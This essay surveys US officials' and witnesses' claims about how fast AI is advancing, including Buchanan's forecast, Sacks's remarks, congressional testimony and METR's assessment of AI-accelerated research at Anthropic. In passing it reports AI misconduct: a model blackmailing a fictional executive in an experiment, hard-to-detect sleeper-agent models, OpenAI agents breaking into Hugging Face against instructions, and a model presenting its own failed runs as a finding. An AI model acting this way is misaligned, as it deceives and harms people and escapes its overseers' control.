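# What US government officials have said about how fast AI is advancing

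## Ben Buchanan's forecast of March 2025

Since 2025, people in or close to the US government have given conflicting public accounts of how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is improving and when it might match or surpass people. Most refer to one of two levels of ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost any cognitive task at least as well as a person, though speakers use different thresholds. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people at virtually every cognitive task. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level.

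Predictions that AGI will arrive soon often rely on recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster. If the loop runs quickly, AI might go from roughly human level to superintelligence within months or a few years, which people in the field call a rapid takeoff. The loop might also run slowly or stall, so a person can expect AGI soon and still doubt a rapid takeoff.

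Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, came closer than most officials to making a checkable claim about how fast AI is advancing. Such a claim needs a defined level of ability and a date, so saying that AI is advancing very fast is not enough. Officials tend to mix claims about speed, danger and policy in a single answer. Claims about danger or policy don't provide a level or a date, since someone might think AGI is two years away and harmless, or thirty years away and catastrophic.

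### What Buchanan forecast

Buchanan taught at Georgetown University before working in the White House for all four years of the Biden administration, partly on the National Security Council (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Ben Buchanan*). He was special adviser for AI from June 2023 until January 2025 (Legal Tech News, *Former White House Special Adviser*, 2025) and was responsible for coordinating the administration's actions on AI (Berkman Klein Center, *Ben Buchanan*). He had left office by March 4, 2025, when the New York Times published his interview with the columnist Ezra Klein, "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming," so he was speaking for himself and not for any government.

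The boldest date in the interview came from Klein, who opened by saying that people from AI companies and government had been telling him AGI would arrive in two to three years, during Donald Trump's second term. Two to three years from the interview is between March 2027 and March 2028.

Buchanan said he did not love the term AGI, but he thought it would fit the systems of the next couple of years, quite likely while Trump was president. He gave a standard definition, "a system capable of doing almost any cognitive task a human can do," and doubted that AI would quite meet it in the next four years or so. He did expect something like it, with systems of remarkable breadth that would outdo people in some cases.

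The forecast has a firm deadline of January 20, 2029, when Trump's term ends, but the level of ability is rather vague, and "quite likely" is not a numerical probability. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who once worked for Klein, interpreted the forecast even more loosely in Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, saying Buchanan expected "transformative AI" before the end of the decade. That term usually means AI that changes the economy and society on a very large scale, whether or not it can do everything a person can.

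Buchanan based his forecast on trend lines, which he said had looked very clear from the White House, where he had no company to promote. He cited no classified findings. He also pointed out that AI, unlike earlier revolutionary technologies, had developed without Defense Department money. Klein's title is a little misleading, because officials were mostly watching private companies' results from the outside.

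Buchanan's later conversation in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* gives a better idea of which lines he meant. He discussed scaling laws and compute, the computing power that developers use to train a model. A scaling law is an empirical relationship in which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute C rises, roughly in proportion to C^(−a), where a is a small positive number. A developer can use the curve to estimate the error of a model ten times larger before building it. But the curve doesn't show which jobs a model with a given error could do, and a date for AGI depends on that. Extending the line to AGI therefore requires a further judgment, which may be a good one.

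Buchanan expected AGI, or something near it, to bring large economic, military and intelligence advantages, and he wanted the United States to have them first. (He told Legal Tech News in June 2025 that there were uses of AI he wanted the country to have before China, "full stop.") He expected AI to help attackers find weaknesses in software and help defenders repair them. He also agreed with Klein that systems at or near AGI could replace people in cognitively demanding work, or at least in key parts of it.

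Klein found the Biden administration's response oddly small given the forecast. He said it had done very little to hold AI back, since nearly everything was voluntary and companies only had to share safety data. He asked why, if the most transformative technology in history was a couple of years away, nobody could say what to do about it beyond controlling exports of advanced chips.

Buchanan answered that the administration had been laying a foundation for something that would arrive after it left office. He argued that chip controls were worth having early under almost any scenario because they gained time. He said the AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing AI models, would give the next administration something to work with, whichever party it came from. He saw no inconsistency in drawing "the lines on the graph" without having a 14-point plan for 2027 or 2028.

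That position is logically consistent, because a person can be confident that a major change is coming and unsure how to prepare for it. But Klein's challenge raises some doubt about how confident officials were, since people who are nearly certain of an upheaval within one presidential term usually do more than make early preparations. The modest policy fits better with officials who thought AGI in that period was a serious possibility, which is closer to what the Biden White House said while it was in power.

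### What the Biden White House said in office

The fullest official statement was the National Security Memorandum on AI, which Biden signed in October 2024. The memorandum treats AI as an era-defining technology and describes a shift toward more general-purpose systems, built mostly by private companies. It sets no date for AGI, but it does set deadlines for government agencies. For example, Biden directed the AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models (the most capable models of their time) within 180 days. While still in office, Buchanan discussed the memorandum and the institute together as achievements of the administration in CSIS's *U.S. Priorities for Domestic and International AI Governance with Ben Buchanan*. He described much the same foundations to Klein.

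Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the memorandum in a speech at the National Defense University. He called the pace of change breathtaking but declined to pick a timeline. Some experts expected explosive growth and others expected a plateau, and Sullivan wanted the government to be ready for the whole range of possibilities in 2025, 2027, 2030 and beyond.

By January 2025, days before leaving office, Sullivan sounded more urgent. He told Axios that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether the United States or China came out ahead. He didn't say when AGI would arrive, and a listener could accept everything he said while thinking human-level AI was fifteen years off.

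Buchanan's forecast therefore went further than the public position of the government he had served. It may well reflect what officials were saying privately to one another, but the public record from late 2024 shows that the White House was preparing for several possible outcomes.

### The objections of Gary Marcus and AI Now

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry's claims, replied within a day of the interview. In *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, he accepted Buchanan's definition and put the chance of meeting it within two to three years at "almost zero."

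Marcus based his reasoning on a list of abilities that AGI would need. It should reliably apply abstractions to new cases, however different from its training examples, reason over abstractions, keep track of individuals and their properties without making things up, and handle complex sentence structure. Marcus had published the same list in 2001 and saw no principled solution to any item on it. He noted that a leading model at the time still failed to multiply very long numbers, which a calculator does easily. He argued that either all the problems would be solved at once, some would take longer than three years, or AGI was impossible. He thought the second possibility by far the most plausible, especially after OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had disappointed many reviewers.

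Marcus aimed most of this at Klein. He praised Buchanan for asking for "intellectual humility," then added an update saying Klein had written to him that Buchanan probably meant humility about what to do, not about timing. The transcript supports Klein's reading, since Buchanan made the remark in answer to a question about policy and said in the same answer that the technology was coming pretty soon.

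The best answer to Marcus is that a problem can shrink without anyone finding a principled solution to it. By November 2026, the weaknesses of Anthropic's newest model were no longer mainly simple errors or hallucinations (false claims stated confidently), according to the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). There is also some evidence of progress on unfamiliar cases, which Marcus cares about most. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described tests on the strategy video game Slay the Spire. In six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. The game is nearly a decade old, so the models had probably been trained on a lot of advice about it. The testers therefore also tried the 2026 sequel, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 35% of games at the hardest setting. Top human players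 win about 95%. This looks like real but incomplete generalization, which partly supports both sides.

Forecasters have meanwhile moved toward Klein's dates. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported experts saying that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is now speeding up AI research. Marcus could still turn out to be right about AGI in the strict sense, since his "almost zero" covers the period to March 2028, but a probability that low has become hard to defend.

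Marcus also suspected that the industry had persuaded officials to accept its timeline. *The AGI Mythology*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, makes a fuller version of this argument. It argues that the promise of imminent AGI works as a sales pitch that keeps investment flowing into ever larger computing projects, excuses their costs, and shifts public attention from what present systems do to people to what future ones might do. The institute says governments join in when they back American companies in a race to AGI, and it cites the Klein interview as an example. It also cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

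AI Now is right that companies gain from the belief, but a claim can be true even if it benefits the person making it. Klein also chose Buchanan partly because he had no tie to an AI lab. The survey is weaker evidence on timing than it looks, because the question was about a method. A researcher could doubt that scaling alone would be enough and still expect someone to find by 2029 whatever else is needed. A narrower worry remains about where the evidence came from. Buchanan was relying on trends in the companies' own products, and a trend in test scores may be a poor guide to how well AI does useful work. AI Now made this complaint explicitly, calling tests with clear, closed-ended questions poor stand-ins for what the companies promise.

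### The forecast against real work in late 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, has since run a test that addresses much of this complaint. It began with the group's *How close is AI to taking my job*, in which the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks from work at Epoch. The agents failed all three, and Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

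Epoch then widened the trial. Mantell and Stewart report that in the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model got its own workspace, about the same background information as a new employee, and one attempt at each task, with no human help. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders checked the output against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet, and Epoch could safely hand over a task only if the model scored 100%. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

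Many of the failures came from poor judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported those blanks as a key finding about the models being tested. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read, even though it had plenty of examples of Epoch's house style.

In November Epoch published results for newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached the level of a hired contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks the models recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred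 their own output to better human work, which suggests that telling a model to check and revise its work would not fix everything.

Under Buchanan's strict definition, AGI had not arrived by November 2026, because a system that fails every one of these ordinary cognitive tasks that people do at a computer can't do "almost any" such task to a professional standard. However, the tasks come from a single organization, whose staff are presumably better at them than most people would be. Epoch had also dropped a basic chart-making task before the October results because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Hong and colleagues say the organization now partly automates that step. If testers remove the tasks that AI has mastered, the rest will always make AI look unready.

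A model can average 82% and still complete very few tasks in full. If a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one with an independent probability of 0.82, it will meet all 20 about 2% of the time (0.82^20 ≈ 0.02). If the probability rises to 0.98, it will meet them all about two-thirds of the time. Real requirements are not independent, so the exact figures mean little. But the pattern matters for a forecast with two years left to run, because models can fail nearly every complete task for a long while and then, after a fairly modest improvement, start passing most of them.

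Buchanan's looser version, "something like" AGI, is much closer to being met. Mollick used a similar standard, whether AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer, and judged Fable 5.2 "almost" there, though it still falls well behind people in some areas. Under this looser version, the forecast has arguably nearly come true, with more than two years to spare. Judging it by the definition Buchanan gave will have to wait, possibly until January 2029.

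## David Sacks's claims that AI would grow a millionfold and that fears of runaway progress were wrong

David Sacks made his best-known claims about AI while he held a White House job, so they have more official weight than Buchanan's interview. Trump appointed him adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in December 2024. Sacks is a venture capitalist and a partner at Craft Ventures, which he co-founded. On March 26, 2026, he said he was stepping down because his time as a special government employee had run out, Bose reported for Reuters. Such employees can work no more than 130 days in any 12 months. Sacks became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which can make recommendations but not carry them out. He still had direct access to the president in September, according to *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026).

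In May 2025 Sacks predicted a millionfold increase in AI's resources within four years. In August he said that people who feared runaway progress had been wrong. These claims are mostly about different things, so they conflict less than they seem to.

### The millionfold calculation

Sacks made the May prediction on *All-In*, the technology podcast he co-hosts. He said that algorithms (the methods developers use to build and run models), chips and data centers were each improving three- to fourfold a year. At a little over threefold a year, growth compounds to about tenfold in two years and a hundredfold in four. Sacks multiplied the three gains together and got a millionfold gain by the end of the presidential term.

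The multiplication is fine as a round figure, but the product is very sensitive to the yearly rate. If each factor triples every year, it grows 81 times in four years, and the product is 81^3, or about 530,000. If each quadruples every year, it grows 256 times, and the product is about 17 million. The deadline also matters a bit, because Trump's term ends in January 2029, about three years and eight months after the podcast. If each factor grows tenfold every two years, the product would be roughly 300,000 by then.

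A bigger problem is the third factor, which Sacks called "the raw compute that's available." If he meant the total computing power in data centers, he counted the improvement in chips twice, because total computing power is the number of chips multiplied by the power of each one. The correct product would then be 100 for algorithms times 100 for computing power, or 10,000. The product reaches a million only if the third factor is the number of chips alone. The world would then need 100 times as many chips, each 100 times as powerful, and total computing power would have to grow tenfold every year.

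A hundredfold gain in chip performance in four years would be extraordinary. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, gives only a fourfold gain in that time. Designers of AI chips have other ways to gain speed, such as less precise arithmetic, but a hundredfold gain would still be exceptional. At Sacks's rates, each factor should have grown about 5.6-fold by November 2026, 18 months in, and their product about 180-fold.

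Even if all three factors stay on schedule, a million times more input won't make AI a million times better. Under the scaling laws that Buchanan discussed, if the exponent *a* is 0.05, a million times more compute would only cut a model's prediction error by about half, since (10^6)^(−0.05) ≈ 0.5. That reduction might let the model do many new jobs or only a few.

Sacks expected some of the millionfold gain to lower prices, some to raise the performance of the best models, and some to increase the total amount of AI in use. If the economy ends up running 100 times as much AI at a hundredth of the price, for example, that accounts for a factor of 10,000 and leaves a factor of 100 for making the models better.

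The May claim is a forecast about resources. It has a deadline but doesn't include any level of ability, so a person could accept every number in it without having a view on when AGI will arrive.

### The post of August 2025

On August 9, 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, Sacks published a post on X that began, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." "Doomer" is a dismissive label for people who expect advanced AI to bring catastrophe. Sacks was rejecting a scenario in which the leading model uses its intelligence to improve itself, leaves its rivals far behind and quickly becomes a godlike superintelligence. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the post on Marginal Revolution under the title *David Sacks is correct*.

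Sacks observed first that the leading models were clustering around similar benchmark scores. This is decent evidence that no company had pulled ahead of the others, but it is almost no evidence of how fast AI was advancing, since five companies can stay level while all advancing very quickly. Benchmarks also have maximum scores, so the best models will bunch together as they approach the top.

His second observation was that companies kept leapfrogging one another with each release, which he thought should be impossible in a rapid takeoff. This is his best argument, because if AI were doing most of the work of improving AI, the company with the best model would also do the fastest research, and its lead should grow. The fact that rivals regularly overtake the leader suggests that AI's help with research is still too small to outweigh talent, money and luck. But Sacks was describing August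 2025, and many of the people he was criticizing expected the takeoff later. The scenario "AI 2027," for example, placed it in 2027.

Third, Sacks wrote that models were specializing in areas such as coding, math and personality, rather than one model becoming all-knowing. This is weak evidence against a single system becoming dominant, and weaker evidence against rapid progress, because coding is a large part of AI research and a model that specializes in it could help a company speed up its own work.

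Sacks also wrote that models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function," meaning that a person had to choose the goal. He said people also had to supply the context, write detailed prompts, check the output and repeat the process until it was useful. These limits describe how far AI was from AGI at the time. They also matter for the speed of progress, because research moves more slowly if a person has to check every step. However, AI can make research much faster even while people remain involved.

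The rest of the post was mainly about markets and power. Sacks welcomed competition among five major American companies and expected open-source models, which offer 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost, to play an important role. He thought the most likely AI dystopia was an alliance of corporate and state power, which is harder to form when several strong companies compete. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* seems right that his main point was that one model dominating all the others now looked far-fetched.

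Sacks hedged more than his opening line suggests. He wrote that the race was very dynamic, "so this could change," and that nothing guaranteed the current state would last. He also praised "strong improvement" in quality, usability and value for money. According to some later summaries, he predicted "incremental" progress, but that word doesn't appear in the post.

He was more direct about speed on the podcast, where he said that "we're not in like a loop of recursive self-improvement" and that the leading companies weren't suddenly about to reach AGI. Sacks was describing the situation at the time and didn't mention 2028, though people have since treated the remark as a forecast through that year. Being about the present makes the remark easier to defend but less useful as a forecast.

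Cowen agreed with Sacks and called the replies to the post "rather unconvincing." He was pleased with GPT-5 but thought it counted against the more extreme scenarios, both destructive and utopian. A single product is weak evidence for that. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several of the four measures of AI capability it examined, apparently coinciding with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. On the tasks researchers could measure, AI was advancing faster when Sacks wrote than it had been two years earlier, though the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

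A press article, *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025), noted that it was unclear which five companies Sacks meant, and that Craft Ventures had moved to sell its stakes in two AI developers, Meta and xAI, when he began advising the White House. Sacks had also called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself." Lichtenberg countered with a survey by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas that showed layoffs jumping 140% in July 2025, with nearly half connected to AI and "technological updates." Employers' stated reasons for layoffs aren't very reliable, and layoffs are evidence about AI's effects, which can be large or small however fast AI is advancing.

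The May and August claims are compatible. If chips, data centers and better methods are available to several companies at once, all of them can improve quickly without one necessarily pulling far ahead. Sacks's millionfold figure also assumes a constant yearly rate, which fits an expectation of rapid growth without recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement would make the rate itself rise, starting with algorithms. His remark about AGI being overhyped is harder to reconcile with his forecast. Someone who expects a millionfold increase in resources by 2029 needs a reason to think it won't produce AGI, and the need for prompting and checking in 2025 is a weak reason.

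### What Sacks said in 2026

Most of Sacks's public remarks in 2026 were about policy. In January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he worried that the United States could lose the AI race because of a "fit of pessimism" and 1,200 different state AI laws (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*).

His arguments against regulation did depend on how fast AI was advancing, though. In the spring, after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials, the White House considered a 90-day government review of new frontier models. Basu reports that Trump weakened the plan when Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was an eternity in frontier AI. In June, Sacks said in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, "so really, every month counts."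 A three-month delay does much harm only if a lot happens in three months, so Sacks was treating AI progress as very fast when he argued against regulation. This is consistent with his 2025 case against the pessimists, which did not require progress to be slow.

In September, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning about human extinction, Sacks said of the public reaction, "I think this is becoming a panic," according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Two days later he blamed public concern on a "fear-mongering playbook," Rozen (2026) reported in *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by ‘fear-mongering playbook’*. He said developers should be responsible for the safety of their products and liable when something goes wrong, and that no new regulation was needed. These claims are about danger and policy, and are consistent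 with almost any timeline for AI progress.

By late October, Sacks was discussing recursive self-improvement very differently. In *萨克斯称Anthropic控制AI节奏呼吁实为RSI不在场证明*, the Chinese finance blog 历史的进城 (2026) published a translation of remarks in which he said that Anthropic was pushing recursive self-improvement extremely fast. He said the public call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to pace AI development was a kind of alibi, because if the process went badly wrong, the company could say it had wanted everyone to slow down and others had refused. He also predicted that Anthropic and the doomers would split, because the company would have to pursue recursive self-improvement to keep its lead and the doomers fear a breakaway superintelligence most.

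The English wording may have differed, so the details need some caution. In 2025, Sacks had used the absence of a loop to argue that the fears were mistaken. A year later, he described Anthropic, a leading company, as racing to create one, though he didn't say it had succeeded. His complaint was about the company's sincerity.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A few days after those remarks appeared, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, published the most direct evidence so far on whether a loop has begun. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held some 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave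 it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing the data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

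A faster pace doesn't by itself mean a loop, since a company can also speed up by buying more computers. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR was confident the change was not explained by faster growth in training compute. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, AI would then account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace.

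Earlier evidence supported the same conclusion. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. That's a big assumption, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the conclusion. METR's later assessment is stronger evidence because it measures how quickly the models improved rather than how much code people produced.

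The estimate is uncertain. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR said the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Lorica points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not apply to messier work.

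Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

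Anthropic's public account of its speed in August was closer to an understatement than an exaggeration. The company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report called it plausible that the company had passed that level, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)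 found it plausible that the company's July models had done so, but agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low. In early November, as Cotra noted, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, the company said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

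Sacks's claim that there was no loop holds up fairly well for the time when he made it. METR used the months up to October 2025 as its baseline, and it thought that causes other than AI probably contributed to the first speed-up late that year. Even in the spring of 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might be starting an acceleration but that it was too early to tell. By November the claim no longer held, at least at Anthropic, where the pace had doubled, probably mostly because of AI.

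This would become a runaway loop if, for example, every two years' worth of progress at the old pace doubled the speed of research again. At twice the old speed, the next two years' worth would take one year, the following two would take six months, the two after that would take three months, and the whole infinite series would fit into two years. Cotra calculated that naively extrapolating this kind of compounding implies superintelligence within a year. If each improvement instead gets harder to find as fast as AI gets better at finding it, the pace stays at about double. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but one year of data isn't enough to distinguish well between these two paths.

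In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) also argues that recursive self-improvement has no single starting moment, since people leave the process gradually as AI takes over more of it. Mowshowitz sees a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027 but worries that some people now treat that as the baseline. Because the shift is gradual, Sacks's yes-or-no statement that "we're not in a loop" is hard to judge as right or wrong, and a measured change in the pace of progress is a better guide.

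Sacks's argument about one company pulling ahead has held up better than his argument about the loop. Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest public models are roughly tied on Epoch's benchmark index, much as he would have expected. But public models may be a poor guide to a company's real position, because the companies also have stronger models they haven't released.

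## Testimony to Congress on when AGI will arrive

Congress has heard many predictions about AGI, but most came from people who work for AI companies, used to work for them, or study them from outside. The government officials who testified gave hardly any dates.

AI company staff have seen models that the public hasn't, but their employers want customers, investors and favorable laws, which are easier to get if AGI seems close. Former staff can speak more freely, though some of them quit because they were worried, and what they know goes out of date quickly. Researchers and advocates usually have no product to sell, but some run organizations that would matter much less if AGI were far away. Lying to Congress is a crime, but a sincere forecast that turns out wrong isn't a lie, so testifying doesn't make a forecast much more reliable.

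Early witnesses disagreed widely. In May 2023 Gary Marcus told senators that AGI wasn't close and was possibly 50 years away. In September 2024 William Saunders, who had left OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that AGI could arrive in as little as three years. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said at the same hearing that the leading companies were treating human-level AI as a serious goal. Toner testified again in May 2025 and listed the dates company leaders had given for AGI.

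Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators on May 8, 2025, that AGI was a "weakly defined term." That is a fair description, but it is also convenient for a company, because it is hard to hold a company to claims about a vague term.

### The House hearing of June 2025

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held the most detailed discussion of timelines on June 25, 2025, transcribed in *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). Jack Clark, co-founder and head of policy at Anthropic, said in his written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), that powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027." Anthropic uses "powerful AI" to mean AI well beyond today's, which it describes as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter."

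Clark read nearly the same sentence at the hearing, but his wording varied when members questioned him. He told one member that Anthropic expected "truly transformative technology to arrive" at the end of 2026, and another that powerful AI "arrives" then or in early 2027. He told a third that very powerful systems would come in "single-digit years," and a fourth that Congress should be ready to discuss their effects on society in three or four years.

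These claims are quite different because a system is buildable once a company has the methods, chips and money to make it, which could be many months before anyone finishes it. That makes the written version the easiest to satisfy, though it is also the hardest to check.

Clark didn't explain how Anthropic had arrived at the date. The best evidence for it in his written statement is a test he cited to show that the Chinese company DeepSeek was behind. Anthropic had asked several models to speed up the training of another AI model. Claude Sonnet 3.6, from October 2024, achieved a median speedup of about 26%. Claude Opus 4, released seven months later, achieved 200%, while DeepSeek's newest model managed only 8.5%. An experienced human engineer achieved 400%. The results also show AI improving very quickly at a piece of AI research, though it still fell well short of a good engineer.

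Clark also asked the committee for tighter controls on chip exports to China, more government testing of AI, faster adoption of AI by federal agencies, and 50 gigawatts of new power capacity by 2027. A short timeline makes all four more urgent, and Anthropic would gain from at least the last two. But Clark also volunteered that Claude had tried to blackmail a fictional executive in an experiment, which suggests he wasn't only trying to sell Claude.

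Mark Beall had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and now led government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He said the United States was in two races: a race with China for commercial and military advantage, and a race toward superintelligence that he called "humanity against time." He said nobody knew when AGI would arrive, but cited a "San Francisco consensus" that it might come before anyone was ready. He later said superintelligence could come "in the next several years," which is too vague to check.

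Beall put the red line at an AGI-level system that could build its own successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement. His advice doesn't depend on a timeline, because testers could look for that ability whether it appeared in 2027 or 2040.

No witness argued that progress would be slow. Thomas Mahnken, who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank, came closest. He said it was "difficult, if not impossible" to predict how the competition over AI would develop or how people would adopt the technology. That is a reason to doubt Clark's date of 2027, but not a reason to expect a later one. Mahnken's main worry was that the United States would move too slowly.

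Lawmakers from both parties mostly took rapid progress for granted. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, showed a clip from "The Matrix" and described its robot army as a form of AGI, which he defined as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention. He was working on a bill to require that AGI be aligned with human values. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked what mistakes Congress might make "in the AGI world" and whether Chinese AI could behave one way for six months and then another. Clark said that such "sleeper agents" were very hard to detect.

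Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, called AGI a precursor to superintelligence. She said people were still struggling to manage systems that hallucinate and behave unpredictably, and that these were probably the simplest systems they would ever have to manage. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own AI, but ran out of time and requested written answers. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said he understood that AI would soon be able to do its own research and development. Nobody asked Clark or Beall for the evidence behind their timelines.

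On December 2, 2025, Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on Biden's National Security Council before joining Anthropic, told Congress that powerful AI would probably arrive during the current administration. His forecast therefore runs to January 2029, the same deadline as Buchanan's and almost two years later than Clark's. Both Anthropic forecasts could be right, and Chhabra may only have been more cautious than Clark.

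### What Michael Kratsios said about pace

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The office knew about Anthropic's timeline from the company's March 2025 recommendations for the administration's AI Action Plan. On September 10, 2025, Kratsios answered senators' questions about the finished plan for well over an hour. Neither he nor any senator brought up AGI or when it might arrive, according to the transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026). They talked about chips, electricity, state laws, political bias in chatbots and the export of American technology.

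Kratsios predicted that if AI could choose experiments and send them to automated laboratories, the pace of discovery would be "dramatically improved." He also said the science of evaluating AI models was "certainly not advanced enough." That would be a decent reason for declining to forecast AGI, although he didn't give it as one.

At a House hearing in January 2026, George Whitesides, a California Democrat, asked Kratsios how he saw the risk of recursive self-improvement and said it was probably irresponsible not to have a plan for superintelligent systems. Kratsios replied that the government should fund research on the subject, but that trying to regulate "hypothetical harms" could do more harm than good (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*).

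Kratsios's answer was about policy, and he didn't say whether he thought recursive self-improvement was close, distant or impossible. A harm can be hypothetical only months before it happens. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, made this point later in the hearing, saying "what's theoretical today could be real tomorrow." In November, METR's assessment of Anthropic made part of this less theoretical.

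Kratsios's goals for science give a better hint of the pace he had in mind. He told the House that the Genesis Mission, a federal program to apply AI to research, aimed to double the output of American research and development in a decade. He said this would be the most transformational leap in scientific innovation the world had ever seen. Doubling in ten years requires growth of about 7% a year, which would be a great achievement by historical standards but is a modest goal for a country that expects millions of artificial geniuses by 2027. Kratsios may, however, have chosen a goal he was confident of reaching rather than one that matched his forecast.

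### Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of September 2026

On September 30, 2026, a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on AI agents that act against their instructions. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, said Altman had declined an invitation to testify (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

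Daniel Kokotajlo used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, and resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He now leads the AI Futures Project, the small nonprofit that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. In his opening remarks in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build superintelligence by automating AI research. He guessed there was about a 50% chance that AI research would be automated by the end of 2028.

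The forecast is about AI that can do the whole research process, which isn't the same as superintelligence. Kokotajlo reasoned that AI already writes almost all the code at these companies, and that they have begun training it to do the rest of the research. Once they succeed, he said, they could run groups of AI researchers hundreds of times larger than the group of about a thousand agents that attacked Hugging Face. People would then be like a board of directors, relying on AI to explain what the rest of the company was doing as everything sped up.

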